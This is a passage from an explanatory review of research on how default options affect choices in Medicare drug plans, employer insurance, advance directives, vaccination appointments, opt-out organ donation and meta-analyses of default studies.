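A defender of the popular claim can reply that these people had a lot at stake but didn't know the payoffs well, as would probably be true of a 76-year-old with several illnesses choosing among unfamiliar plans. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues suggest that many people may not have known that they could switch in any month, or at all, or that plans cover different drugs.

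The prescription records partly support this reply. In the worst-fitting plans, spending fell by 12.6%, but the number of prescriptions filled fell by only about 1% and the days of medicine supplied by about 4%. So most patients apparently still got medicine, and some of the loss came from getting a cheaper drug instead of the usual one. A patient whose doctor had changed the prescription might not have connected the change with her insurance plan, or felt that she had lost anything.

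However, people could hardly miss a refusal at the pharmacy, and they had just spent at least two years in a plan that may have covered the same drug. Repeated refusals give even someone with only a vague idea of the other plans more reason to look into them. Yet people with many uncovered drugs were barely more likely to act than people with few.

The reply also doesn't support the reassuring version of the frictional model. As in the Sacramento electricity experiment, people may have compared the effort of switching with a guess about their loss that had little to do with the real one. Whether they were mistaken or not paying attention, a bad default could still harm them a great deal.

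The Medicare results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that high stakes make defaults harmless, but they don't contradict the idea that defaults matter most when payoffs are unclear. They provide little evidence about preference strength, because the researchers knew which drugs people took but not how much they cared about taking them. An experiment that told a random half of the people which of their drugs the new plan didn't cover would show whether people kept the default because they didn't know what it covered or because they weren't paying attention.

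### Why laboratory results look different

Recent experiments by Caplin and co-authors, Bronchetti and co-authors, and Morrison and Taubinsky found that people paid much more attention when more was at stake. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues, who cite these experiments, argue that an experiment inherently draws attention to the decision. A volunteer in a laboratory already knows that she has a question to answer. A larger reward can make her think harder, but the experiment can't show whether she would have opened the letter at home.

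The same distinction helps explain why another study of Part D seems to disagree. Brown and Jeon (2024), in *Endogenous Information and Simplifying Insurance Choice*, found evidence that people learn more about plans when an uninformed choice would have larger consequences. Their sample included only people who had to choose, because they were new or their old plan was no longer available, so none of them had a default.

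Brown and Jeon measured the stakes by how widely a person's likely pharmacy costs varied across the available plans. As the stakes rose, the chance of choosing the cheapest plan first fell, then began to increase above roughly $360. Their explanation is that premiums are easy to see and pharmacy costs are hard to work out. When pharmacy costs differ little between plans, a person can do well by picking a low premium. As the differences grow, that shortcut works less well, until they are large enough to make researching the plans worthwhile.

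The improvement was modest. The same person was about 2 percentage points less likely to choose the cheapest plan in years when her stakes were in the second-highest fifth than in years when they were in the lowest, and about 1 point less likely when they were in the highest. High stakes therefore seem to make people choose somewhat more carefully once they have to choose, but the people in the lottery never had to choose.

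### Other insurance markets

Most people in Part D don't get the low-income subsidy, and by default they stay in last year's plan. They can normally switch only during about seven weeks each autumn, and about 10% do so each year. In *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D* (2021), Heiss, McFadden and colleagues conclude that inattention is an important reason why so few switch, and that switching costs also play a part, particularly for people who are less able or willing to choose carefully.

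They reached this conclusion with a two-stage model. First, a person either pays attention or doesn't, depending on past events such as a rise in her premium. If she does, she compares next year's plans and switches when the gain exceeds the cost. In a 2019 version of the paper, Heiss and colleagues estimate that the average chance of paying attention in a given year was 32%. So about two-thirds of people didn't consider switching, and about a third of those who did consider it switched. The researchers didn't observe attention directly, and their estimate depends on the assumption that past events affect whether people look at the plans but not which one they then prefer.

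People were more likely to consider switching plans after their premium rose. The average increase was $130 a year for those who switched and $70 for those who stayed. Overspending in the previous year had a similar effect when it was easy to notice. But people were no more likely to pay attention after they developed a chronic illness that needs expensive drugs, which can be a strong reason to change plans. Insurers have to send members a letter each autumn comparing their old and new premiums, whereas a newly ill person has to work out for herself how the illness affects her choice of plan.

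The subsidised group followed a similar pattern. A new premium of a few dollars a month raised switching by about 20 percentage points among people who had picked their own plan, while losing hundreds of dollars' worth of medicine raised active choice by only 2 to 4 points among those who had been placed in one. The first group was probably more attentive to begin with, and some may have switched because paying a monthly bill was awkward. Still, both studies suggest that people respond more to a loss they can see than to a larger one they have to calculate, as does the contrast between the Afghan savers and the Sacramento households.

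Evidence from employer health insurance is consistent with this. In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013), Handel studied a large firm that changed its health plans and prices. Employees who joined in the year premiums rose had to choose a plan, while those who had joined a year earlier could keep the one they had. Each group had about 1,500 people, and the two were almost identical in age and similar characteristics. In *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), a summary for the London School of Economics, Handel reports that the newer employees were much less likely to choose the comprehensive plan, which had become more expensive. He estimates that employees lost an average of $2,032 a year by not reconsidering their choice.

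Economists have often treated the money people lose by not switching plans as the amount they would pay to avoid the trouble of switching. Heiss and colleagues cite an estimate of around $1,700 for Part D, and *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* puts the cost at 44% of the average premium in California's public insurance marketplace. If people reconsider their plan every year, these figures imply an extremely strong dislike of paperwork. If most people never think about switching, the figures measure their losses but are weak evidence of their preferences. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues argue that this inattention explains why the estimates have been so large.

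### Choosing a better default

Carroll and colleagues' case for a default that suits almost nobody depends on people leaving that default, and few would here. If the government gave 100 people the worst-fitting plans instead of the best, about two more would make a choice, and more than 90 would stay in those plans and get less of their usual medicine. In an earlier version of their study, Brot-Goldberg and colleagues conclude that people in this programme are likely to benefit from defaults that match their needs. Maine already uses records of the drugs people take to pick their default plans.

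In markets where people pay their own premiums, better matching can raise the price of generous plans, because healthy people who don't need them leave and those who remain are sicker on average. Handel found that reducing inertia at the firm he studied would have improved individual choices but made this problem substantially worse. By contrast, *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* estimates that removing inertia in California would cut average premiums by 13.2%, because the four insurers that dominate that market would have to compete harder for customers who were willing to leave.

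## End-of-life care, vaccination and organ donation: defaults in decisions of great consequence

Many of the Medicare patients who kept a badly fitting drug plan may never have connected it with the medicine they lost. The stakes are hard to miss for someone filling in an advance directive, where she tells doctors and relatives how to treat her if she becomes too ill to speak for herself, including whether to keep her alive on a machine. If high stakes and full attention were enough to overcome a default, a preselected answer on this form would sway almost nobody.

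### Forms with the answer already marked

Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, tested the effect of defaults on 132 outpatients in Philadelphia. All were at least 50 and had an incurable chest disease, most often lung cancer or chronic lung disease. Each patient received a real directive that asked whether doctors should put comfort or a longer life first, and whether the patient wanted each of five treatments, such as a feeding tube or resuscitation.

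The researchers randomly assigned three versions. One had comfort already marked and the treatments refused, another had life extension marked and the treatments accepted, and the third had nothing marked. To change a marked answer, a patient only had to cross it out and initial another line.

Halpern and a larger team repeated the trial with 515 seriously ill patients at 20 clinics, and *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) reports the results for 492 of them. The table shows how many chose comfort as their goal. The columns for all patients count anyone who didn't return a valid form as not choosing comfort.

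| Goal marked on the form | 2013, returned forms | 2013, all patients | 2020, returned forms | 2020, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 77% | 50% | 63.5% | 33.9% |
| None | 61% | 47% | 49.5% | 28.5% |
| Life extension | 43% | 31% | 37.5% | 22.0% |

Among patients who returned a form, the default effect was 34 percentage points in 2013 and 26 in 2020, with margins of error of about 23 and 14 points. Choices about particular treatments also shifted toward the default. In 2013, 54% refused a feeding tube when refusal was the default, compared with 26% when acceptance was the default.

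Physical effort can't explain much of this. It is also hard to explain by patients taking the marks as their own doctor's advice, because the nurse told everyone that their type of form would be chosen at random. But patients didn't learn exactly how the forms differed until they had returned them, so some may still have read the marks as a recommendation.

The marked option also came first in the list, which could have helped it. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of position from that of the default by surveying 179 patients with advanced cancer in Shandong, China. When life extension was marked, 66% chose it, compared with 33% when comfort was marked. On blank forms, 58% chose life extension when comfort came first and 37% when life extension came first, so coming first did not help an option. But the two groups had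 only 43 people each, and this unexpected 21-point gap mostly shows how imprecise results from such small groups are. The patients also knew that their answers would not affect their treatment.

### Whether patients lack settled preferences

Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients have no deep-seated preferences about care at the end of life. They argue that people develop firm preferences by making a choice often and seeing how it turns out, and that neither is possible with choices about dying.

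Their evidence for this comes from phone calls made after patients returned their forms. A researcher explained the defaults to each patient, read the patient's choices back and asked whether to change anything. Only 2 of 95 patients wanted to reconsider. One changed only the person who would make decisions on his behalf, and the other never returned a new form, so nobody changed their goal of care.

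This is weaker evidence than it seems. Compared with the blank form, the defaults appear to have swayed about 16% of the 26 patients whose form had comfort marked and 18% of the 35 whose form had life extension marked. That is about ten patients, and only they had an obvious reason to switch. By then the completed directive was itself a default, because replacing it meant filling in another form and finding two witnesses or a notary. The ten may also have come to believe in the answer marked on their form, as Dhingra and colleagues think their students did when dividing money.

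Many patients overrode the default. Halpern and colleagues report that 57% chose differently from it, but this counts all 33 people whose form had no default. Their percentages imply that 21 of the 61 patients with a marked goal rejected it. Comparing patients who had a default with those who had a blank form gives a better measure of resistance. In the 2020 trial, 49.5% chose comfort on the blank form, and 37.5% still chose it when life extension was marked. So about three quarters of those who would have chosen comfort did so despite the default. Roughly the same proportion of those who would not have chosen comfort rejected it when it was marked.

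The goal of care therefore depended on the form for about a quarter of patients in the 2020 study and a third in the 2013 study. The conclusion about unsettled preferences fits these patients but not the majority, unless some of the others left the goal open. Even a quarter may be too high an estimate for seriously ill people in general, because the 2013 study excluded 391 of the 704 patients it approached who already had a directive. People who know what they want are presumably more likely to have one.

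The results of the two trials also fit both main models of default effects. If preferences follow a normal curve, the frictional model uses the two groups with a default to predict that 61% of patients with a blank form would choose comfort in 2013 and 51% in 2020, and the actual figures were 61% and 49.5%. A model in which a third of the patients in 2013 and a quarter in 2020 left the form as it was, and the rest chose freely, predicts 65% and 51%, which the data can't rule out either. The 2013 trial also didn't measure how well patients understood their illness, so those who kept the default answer may have been unsure what they wanted, or may have known what they wanted but not which treatment would provide it.

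Some studies test whether preferences are settled by asking the same patients about them repeatedly. These studies don't use a default, so they avoid the circular inference. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 such studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of them, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Patients with no clear preference at the start were the most likely to change, and those who wanted to die at home were the least likely.

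The review counts any change, however small, and uses the highest figure when a study gives several. The more often researchers asked, the more changes they found, which would happen even if people just answered a little carelessly. Some changes were also sensible, as when patients revised their wishes after a hospital stay or had misunderstood how ill they were. The review is therefore good evidence that many preferences change, but a change in response to the facts doesn't mean the patient had no preference.

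Some values seem fairly stable. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and found that 86% gave a consistent answer about whether being comfortable was important to them, but only 61% did so about extending life. A patient can be sure that comfort matters and still not know how many weeks of life she would give up for it, which is the choice she has to make in the directive. This preference uncertainty seems to describe the people swayed by the forms better than indifference does.

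The defaults' effect on patients' written choices did not extend to their treatment. The 2020 trial found no differences in hospital admissions, place of death, quality of life or the cost of inpatient care, and patients given either default spent no fewer days alive and out of hospital than those given a blank form. In *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* (2020), Halpern writes that he had expected the comfort default to improve quality of life and reduce costs.

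One reason may be that only 264 of the 492 patients returned a valid form. When a patient has no directive, relatives and doctors decide, and American hospitals usually try to extend life. That is also a default, and nearly half of the patients stayed with it whichever option the researchers had marked. Among all 492, the share on record as wanting comfort care was only 12 percentage points higher when the form had comfort marked than when it had life extension marked. Halpern's team considered such figures too low in 2013, because they count everyone who returned nothing as having rejected comfort care. The figures do understate how far a default can shift a stated preference, but a hospital that wants to know what a new form will achieve should use them.

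### Appointments that people can miss

Health services can't vaccinate people who do nothing, so the default in a vaccination campaign is usually an appointment. The person receives a date and place and can attend, cancel or not turn up. This removes the need to book, but it won't sway people who object to the vaccine or help those who never open the letter.

Chapman, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Opting In vs Opting Out of Influenza Vaccination*, gave some university employees a preset appointment for a flu vaccination and told others how to book one. About 45% of the first group were vaccinated, compared with 33% of the second. Lehmann, Chapman and colleagues (2016), in *Changing the default to promote influenza vaccination among health care workers*, tried the same with hospital and clinic staff. Staff given a preset appointment were more likely to have an appointment, and people with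 appointments were more likely to be vaccinated, but the preset appointments had no detectable effect on vaccination overall. Health workers know more than most people about flu and hear the case for the vaccine every winter, so the result fits the popular claim. However, the study, like the one of environmental economists, had no comparison group of people who knew less.

Preset appointments modestly increased COVID-19 vaccination in two very different settings. In an Italian trial by Tentori and co-authors with 2,000 people aged 50 to 59, 13.1% of those given a preset appointment were vaccinated, compared with 9.9% of those given booking instructions. In Sweden, Uppsala County posted appointments to residents born between 1962 and 1971 and sent younger people a text message asking them to book. *Effect of COVID-19 vaccination appointment letters on uptake by sociodemographic characteristics*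 (Varotsis, Hammar and colleagues, 2025) compared people on either side of the birth-year cutoff. About 92% of those born in 1972, who were sent the text message, were vaccinated within 90 days, and the letters raised the rate by about 2 percentage points.

Both effects look small, and the scale problem makes the Swedish one look smaller than it is, because only 8 in every 100 people were left to persuade. The letter brought in about a quarter of them. The odds of vaccination rose by a factor of 1.3 in Uppsala and 1.37 in Italy, so the effect was about as strong in a place where nearly everyone accepted the vaccine as in a trial where almost nine in ten people had not taken it up by the last preset date. However, both estimates are imprecise, and the Swedish letter was about ten times as long as the text message, so some of the letter's effect may have come from the information it contained.

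Researchers disagree about how reluctant the Italian participants were. *Interventions for COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* describes hesitancy in their region as high, and reports the trial team's view that a default can work even among reluctant people. But *How can we promote vaccination of the mass population?* argues that Italians are not especially hesitant by international standards and are more tolerant of changes to defaults. The disagreement would matter less if the trial team had asked people beforehand whether they wanted the vaccine, because a region's average hesitancy can't show whether the default brought in reluctant people or willing people who had not yet booked.

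Varotsis and colleagues found effects among people with little schooling, in every income group, and among immigrants from countries where trust in institutions is low. They did not measure intention or test whether the effects differed between groups. So the appointment studies show that a default can help when people have already seen plenty of publicity about a serious illness, but they can't show whose preferences were weak.

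### Parents who wanted the vaccine

One experiment did separate people by intention, and its results were nearly the opposite of the popular claim. *Default Policies and Parents' Consent for School-Located HPV Vaccination* (Reiter, McRee and colleagues, 2012) surveyed American parents of boys aged 11 to 17. HPV is a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer, and American health authorities had begun recommending the vaccine for boys about a year earlier. Parents imagined that their son's new school offered vaccinations under an opt-in policy, an opt-out policy or one with no default.

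| Parents' own plans for the next year | Consent under opt-in | Consent with no default | Consent under opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the vaccine for their son (121 parents) | 75% | 62% | 52% |
| Undecided (283 parents) | 41% | 34% | 34% |

Reiter and colleagues predicted that opt-out would raise consent, especially among undecided parents, whose views should be easier to change. Instead, it lowered consent by 23 points among parents who wanted the vaccine and made no statistically significant difference among the undecided. They suggest that some parents mistook the opt-out policy for compulsory vaccination, then a controversial subject, or felt that the school was taking over their decision. Parents can object to a school assuming their consent even when they are sure they want their son vaccinated.

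Like Brown and Krishna's suspicious shoppers, these parents may have reacted to what the default implied about whoever set it. Having a preference about the outcome doesn't prevent this reaction and may even strengthen it.

The study had only about 40 willing parents for each policy, so the 23-point drop has a margin of error of about 20 points. For undecided parents, the result is compatible with anything from a 21-point drop to a 7-point rise. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that undecided parents are the most easily swayed, but it also doesn't show that willing parents are more sensitive to defaults.

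Reiter and colleagues also excluded 119 parents who did not want the vaccine, on the grounds that their answers would not be meaningful. These parents would have been the most informative about firm opposition. If the inverted U holds, they should have refused under every policy, so a few dozen consents from them under opt-out would have been important evidence against it.

In real decisions at the doctor's office, by contrast, presuming consent has increased vaccination. *Nudging toward vaccination* reports a randomised trial in 30 American clinics in which some doctors announced that a child was due for the HPV vaccine, assuming the parents would agree, and others opened a conversation about it. The announcements raised vaccination compared with usual care, but the conversations made no significant difference. In an earlier American study, parents whose doctors presumed consent accepted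 vaccines more often but were less satisfied with the visit. Perhaps parents accept a presumption more readily from a doctor they know than from an unfamiliar school. Parents' answers about an imaginary school are also a poor guide to what they would do in a real school or clinic.

### From the donor register to the operating theatre

Opt-out laws for organ donation became the best-known example of a powerful default because they turn so many people into registered or presumed donors. Johnson and Goldstein compared 11 European countries and found that an average of 98% of people counted as consenting in the seven with opt-out laws, against about 15% in the four with opt-in laws. These percentages measure different things, because people in opt-in countries had to actively agree, while those in opt-out countries counted as consenting unless they refused, and many of them had probably never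 considered the question.

A transplant needs much more than a name on a register. The donor has to die in a hospital, usually in intensive care, and have suitable organs. Staff must recognise the person as a possible donor, and in many countries the family must agree. A law about consent affects only one of these conditions. Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026), in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*, show how few people meet them all. In 2025, an audit of 27,865 deaths in English intensive care units and emergency departments identified 5,714 potential donors, and England had 1,207 deceased donors that year.

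England and the Netherlands both switched to opt-out organ donation in 2020. English residents can register a decision if they wish, whereas the Dutch government entered every adult in its register and recorded those who didn't respond as having "no objection". By January 2026 the two registers were very different.

| Recorded position | England (all residents) | Netherlands (adults) |
|---|---|---|
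| Wants to donate | 40% | 34% |
| Refuses | 4% | 31% |
| Leaves it to relatives or a named person | almost nobody | 11% |
| Silent, so the law presumes no objection | 56% | 24% |

In both countries, doctors ask the relatives of someone who recorded no choice before taking any organs, and the relatives refuse in more than half of these cases. Although the law makes donation the default, the family still has to decide, so the default has little scope to work by letting people avoid a decision.

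Families have to guess what the dead person wanted. As in the experiment with starred snacks, people infer less from an accepted default than from an active choice, and in organ donation they are usually right to do so. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) suggests that uncertainty about the dead person's wishes makes relatives more likely to refuse when that person said nothing.

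Suppose that 70% of people in England would be willing to donate. Since 40% have registered a yes, the other 30% must be among the 56% who have registered no decision. A person in that group would then have a 54% chance of being willing, so relatives who took silence as consent would be right only slightly more often than if they guessed at random. The more supporters register, the less anyone can learn from silence. Under opt-in, registering makes a person's wishes clear, and the family of someone who hasn't registered can at least decide without having to treat silence as consent.

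Dutch relatives agreed to donation in 56% of the cases where doctors asked them in 2025, up from 48% in 2020. But doctors no longer approach most families of people who registered a refusal, and the share of potential donors with a registered refusal rose from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025. Many refusals that relatives once gave now come from the register. Among all potential donors, the consent rate rose only from 33.8% in 2017 to 2019 to 35.8% in 2022 to 2025, a difference that could be due to chance.

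In England the consent rate among families fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and consent among all potential donors fell from 37.0% to 35.6%. An official evaluation found that the law was unlikely to have caused the decline. Public opinion of the National Health Service fell sharply over the same years, and families' consent tended to rise and fall with it. Many relatives also understood little about the law and thought the decision was theirs.

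The way the two governments introduced the laws may also have weakened the endorsement channel. Both ran neutral campaigns that emphasised individual choice, and England's presented opting in and opting out as equal choices. Jansen and colleagues, several of whom helped to run these systems, now think the campaigns should have promoted donation more boldly as a shared good. A British working group has advised staff not to mention the law to grieving families, because doing so may provoke resistance. If so, the presumption of consent can put relatives off, as the opt-out school may have put off parents.

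### Countries before and after the law changed

*Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* calls the evidence on opt-out laws mixed. According to *Deceased by default*, earlier research found substantially more transplants from deceased donors in countries with these laws. *An international comparison of deceased and living organ donation/transplant rates* (Shepherd, O'Carroll and Ferguson, 2014) covered 48 countries over 13 years and adjusted for other differences between them. Its results suggested that opt-out might bring more deceased donors but fewer living ones. A later comparison of wealthy countries found no significant difference in deceased donation.

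Countries with opt-out laws may also have better transplant services, or citizens who already favoured donation, and researchers who compare countries can adjust only for what they can measure. Spain, the usual example, passed an opt-out law in 1979 and now has the highest donation rate in the world, but the rate began to climb only about ten years later, after the country had built a network of transplant coordinators. Comparing each country with its own past removes the differences between countries that don't change over time.

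Dallacker and colleagues compared deceased organ donation before and after the switch to opt-out in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, using records up to 2022. The odds that someone would become a deceased donor rose by about 2.7% a year whether or not the law had changed. Switching to opt-out was associated with a 1.7% fall in those odds, with a plausible range from a fall of 6.6% to a rise of 3.5%. The odds didn't rise faster in the years after the switch, so the law was not simply slow to work.

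The study had to leave out 34 of the 39 opt-out countries it identified. Most had changed their law before reliable records began, and some had presumed consent informally for years before it became law. The main model also estimates one average effect for all five remaining countries, so the narrow range overstates the certainty if the law worked in some countries and failed in others.

Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, found signs of that. They compared six places that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 countries that kept opt-in. On average, deceased donors rose by 1.2 per million people a year, or 7%, which was not statistically significant. Argentina and Wales gained about 5 per million relative to the comparison countries, while England lost about 3. England's figure is hard to interpret because it changed its law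 in the first months of the pandemic, when intensive care units had little capacity for transplants.

An increase of about 10% remains possible, but that is much smaller than the gap between 15% and 98% on the registers. Dallacker and colleagues cite a calculation that switching the default alone would raise the number of organs recovered by 0% to 5% in countries that respect the family's wishes. Dutch donor numbers reached a record 360 in 2024, but partly because of new techniques for preserving organs and more donations after euthanasia.

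Opt-out laws may also reduce donation by living people. Güntürkün and colleagues estimate that the number of living donors, most of whom give a kidney, fell by 4.6 per million people, or 29%, after the switch to opt-out. The margin of error runs from almost no change to a fall nearly twice as large, but the estimates showed a fall in all six places. They attribute it to a belief that an opt-out law has solved the shortage. In their survey, Austrians, whose law is opt-out, were less willing than Germans to be living donors for a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger, but just as willing to be one for a close relative.

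That last result unexpectedly fits the popular claim that defaults matter most when preferences are weak. National policy is unlikely to change a parent's reason to donate to a sick child, but the wish to help a stranger is weaker and depends on whether the stranger seems to need help. However, Germans and Austrians may differ in other ways, and because the default in question covers deceased donation, this is a side effect of a default, not a default effect.

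### Firm refusals and married names

In the Netherlands, 31% of adults have registered a refusal to donate their organs, which shows that a legal default doesn't stop people who firmly object from opting out if somebody asks them. In England, only 4% have registered a refusal. The Dutch may be more opposed, but the English system also gives opponents fewer occasions to say so. About 89% of registrations to donate come through driving licence applications, while people can register a refusal only on a website or in an app. Two countries with the same default can therefore have very different opt-out rates, depending on who is prompted to choose.

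Marriage prompts people to consider their surname. In the United States, people who marry keep their own name unless they change it, and changing it means updating identity documents, bank cards and other records. Even so, a 2023 Pew Research Center survey found that 79% of women married to men had taken their husband's name, while 14% had kept their own and most of the rest had combined the two. Among husbands, who had the same legal default, 92% had kept their name.

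Sunstein uses married names as an example of a default that fails because people have strong preferences against it. The case also counts against part of the explanation Halpern and colleagues give for the advance directives, because it shows that a choice can be rare and offer no feedback without being easy to sway. Most people choose a married name once or twice in their lives and never find out how the other choice would have turned out, yet the default has almost no effect on most brides.

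Custom may guide people who lack experience with a decision. A bride knows what her mother and most of her friends did, and relatives may expect the same of her. Taking her husband's name may be the choice she doesn't have to explain. In that case, custom would act as a default of its own and outweigh the legal one. Patients with lung cancer have no comparable tradition to guide decisions about feeding tubes.

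Concluding from the 79% alone that women hold firm views about their names would be circular. Pew also asked women who had never married what they would do, and about a quarter were not sure. Some of them will presumably take a husband's name, despite the paperwork, without ever having strongly preferred it.

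## Meta-analyses: what the pooled studies show about when defaults work

Among the studies of vaccination, organ donation and end-of-life care, only Reiter and colleagues' survey of parents compared the default effect in people with different intentions, and it was too small to be conclusive. Researchers can sometimes learn more by combining many studies in a meta-analysis. Some of those studies will be about choices people care about a great deal and others about choices they hardly notice, so comparing them could test the popular claim that defaults matter most when preferences are weak.

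### How a meta-analysis works

One study may report how many people joined a pension plan, and another how many euros people gave to charity. To combine such results, analysts convert each one to a common scale, usually Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If donors give an average of €14 under one default and €10 under another, and the standard deviation of gifts within each group is €8, d is 0.5.

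For yes-or-no choices, let p be the share who choose an option when it is the default, and r the share who choose it when it isn't. A common formula is

d = 2 arcsin(√p) − 2 arcsin(√r)

A d of 0.68, for example, corresponds to a rise from 5% to 29%, from 33% to 67%, or from 80% to 98%. The formula therefore partly allows for the scale problem, in which an already popular option has little room to gain. The d is 0.86 for Johnson and Goldstein's organ-donor experiment and 0.24 for the larger replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues.

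The analysts then average the results, giving more weight to precise studies. Results differ partly by chance and partly because the default effect really is larger in some settings than in others. A statistic called I² estimates what share of this variation, known as heterogeneity, comes from real differences. To explain those differences, analysts code each study for features such as its subject or country and check whether studies with a given feature found larger effects. A feature that predicts the size of the effect is called a moderator. Nobody assigns features to studies at random, so a moderator may predict the effect only because the studies that share it also have something else in common.

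### Fifty-eight sets of results

Jachimowicz and colleagues searched until May 2017 for studies that compared opt-in with opt-out. They found 58 sets of results in 35 articles, covering 73,675 people, 41,952 of them from a single trial of green electricity tariffs in Germany. The collection includes Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, the first trial of advance directives by Halpern and colleagues, and the Sacramento electricity experiment.

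The average d was 0.68, with a margin of error from 0.53 to 0.83. It fell slightly, to 0.63, after an adjustment made because results from the same article tend to resemble each other. The average of about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices comes from 38 of the 58 sets.

Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, 10 were not significant, and 2 were significantly negative. One of the two negative results is presumably from Reiter and colleagues' survey, in which willing parents consented less often under opt-out.

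I² was about 98%, so sampling error accounts for very little of the variation. I² also rises with study size, so it doesn't measure how far apart the true effects are. But the margin of error around the average implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of very roughly 0.55. If they follow a bell curve, about one default in ten has no effect or backfires, and another one in ten has a d of about 1.4 or more, twice the average. Someone who expects a new default to have an effect of 27 points could easily be badly wrong.

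### Which studies found larger effects

Jachimowicz and colleagues found that default effects were larger in studies of consumer choices, by 0.73 on the d scale, and smaller in studies of environmental choices, by 0.47, although chance could explain the environmental difference (p = 0.08). They detected no influence from any other feature of the studies, including whether the choice was about health, was made in the field or the laboratory, benefited the person or someone else, or had real financial consequences.

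They then asked two trained raters to judge from each study's design how strongly endorsement, ease and endowment were likely to have influenced choices. Effects were 0.32 larger for each step on a three-step scale of endorsement, and 0.31 larger where the raters thought endowment played a role. Ease made no detectable difference. With these ratings in the model, the gap grew to 0.89 for consumer choices and 0.60 for environmental choices. When they calculated the margins of error with a stricter method, the results for endowment and environmental choices fell just short of statistical significance.

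The endorsement result fits the idea that people treat a default as advice. It is weaker evidence that they do so when payoffs are unclear, because the raters judged whether a default looked like a recommendation, not whether people needed one. The endowment rating may be more relevant, because it may partly measure inexperience. The raters' instructions suggested that people may feel more endowed with a default when they have little experience with that kind of choice. Part of the endowment result could therefore reflect poor payoff information or preference uncertainty, but the published figures can't separate these explanations.

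The lack of an effect for ease doesn't show that effort is unimportant. The margin of error allows for an increase of up to about 0.25 for each step on the scale, and few of the studies made opting out difficult. Real policies sometimes do. Chile used to let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement. The two raters also agreed only moderately about ease, and random errors in a rating make its effect look smaller.

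The result for financial consequences is even weaker evidence about stakes. A study counted as having financial consequences if the choice involved any real money, such as giving away part of a small payment for taking a survey. This yes-or-no code doesn't separate people who could lose thousands from people who could lose cents, so it can't test the popular claim that they behave differently.

The 58 results are enough to detect only large differences. The margin of error for the two domains was about 0.5, nearly three quarters of the average effect. A moderator that made defaults a third weaker would probably have gone unnoticed.

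### Why the domain results don't show that weak preferences matter

Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that weaker preferences about consumption than about the environment could explain the domain results, but they had no data on preference strength. They distinguish preference strength from a decision's importance, since a person can think a decision matters a lot without having a firm view about it. They expect such a person to put more effort into choosing, which would weaken defaults that work because accepting them is easy.

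The environmental studies' results vary too much for the explanation to be convincing. The Sacramento default shifted households by 76 points, while a default for environmental economists buying carbon offsets had no detectable effect. Van Gestel and colleagues did measure how committed people were to sustainable living, and found that the default affected committed people about as much as others.

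Ten studies were in more than one domain, including some about consumers choosing green products. For these green-product studies, the model adds 0.89 and subtracts 0.60, so it predicts a slightly larger effect than for a study in neither domain. It is unclear what this implies about how strongly people feel about green products.

Domain can explain only part of the variation. About 64% of it arose between studies in the same article, and only 30% between articles. Studies in one article usually share the same authors and often the same subject, so most of the variation probably comes from details such as how the researchers worded the choice or whom they recruited.

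### A second meta-analysis

*The Nudge Effect of Default Option Settings* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies published through 2020, including some in Chinese. Many of the older studies appear in both meta-analyses, so the two are not independent.

| | Jachimowicz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 58 sets of results from 35 articles | 92 studies from 56 articles |
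| People | 73,675 | 112,212 |
| Average d | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| I² | 98% | 98% |
| Larger effects | Consumer choices, endorsement, endowment | Choices about money, Western samples |
| Smaller effects | Environmental choices | None detected separately |
| No detectable difference | Ease, real financial consequences, who benefits | Real financial consequences, who benefits |

Effects were 0.44 larger in Western samples than in Eastern ones. Zhao and colleagues warn that this result is less reliable because there were few Eastern studies. Those studies may also differ in subject or design. Neither team measured preferences, so the cultural difference doesn't clearly support or contradict the popular claim.

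The result for money is harder to reconcile with the idea that consumer defaults work because people don't care. This domain includes retirement saving, insurance and charitable giving, and some of those choices involve thousands of dollars. People may care about their pensions and still not know which contribution rate is best. The larger effects could therefore be due to unclear payoffs, which would fit the finding by Mrkva and colleagues that defaults have more influence on people with low financial literacy. But this is also a guess made after seeing the result. Zhao and colleagues suggest that defaults affect health choices less partly because many of those studies are about organ donation, which may conflict with religious beliefs. This reasoning is also circular, because they inferred those firm preferences from the smaller effect.

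### Whether the averages are too high

Journals may be more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and researchers may not write up those that don't. A small study can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large, so the small studies that get published tend to overestimate the effect. Researchers have mostly debated how serious this problem is for nudges in general, which include defaults. A nudge changes how a choice is presented while leaving every option open and hardly altering the financial incentives.

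*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled about 450 results from more than 200 studies. It reported an average effect of d = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. Defaults had one of the largest effects, at 0.62. Smaller studies reported larger effects, as would be expected if publication was selective. On the corrected data, the estimated average would fall to 0.31 if selection was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe.

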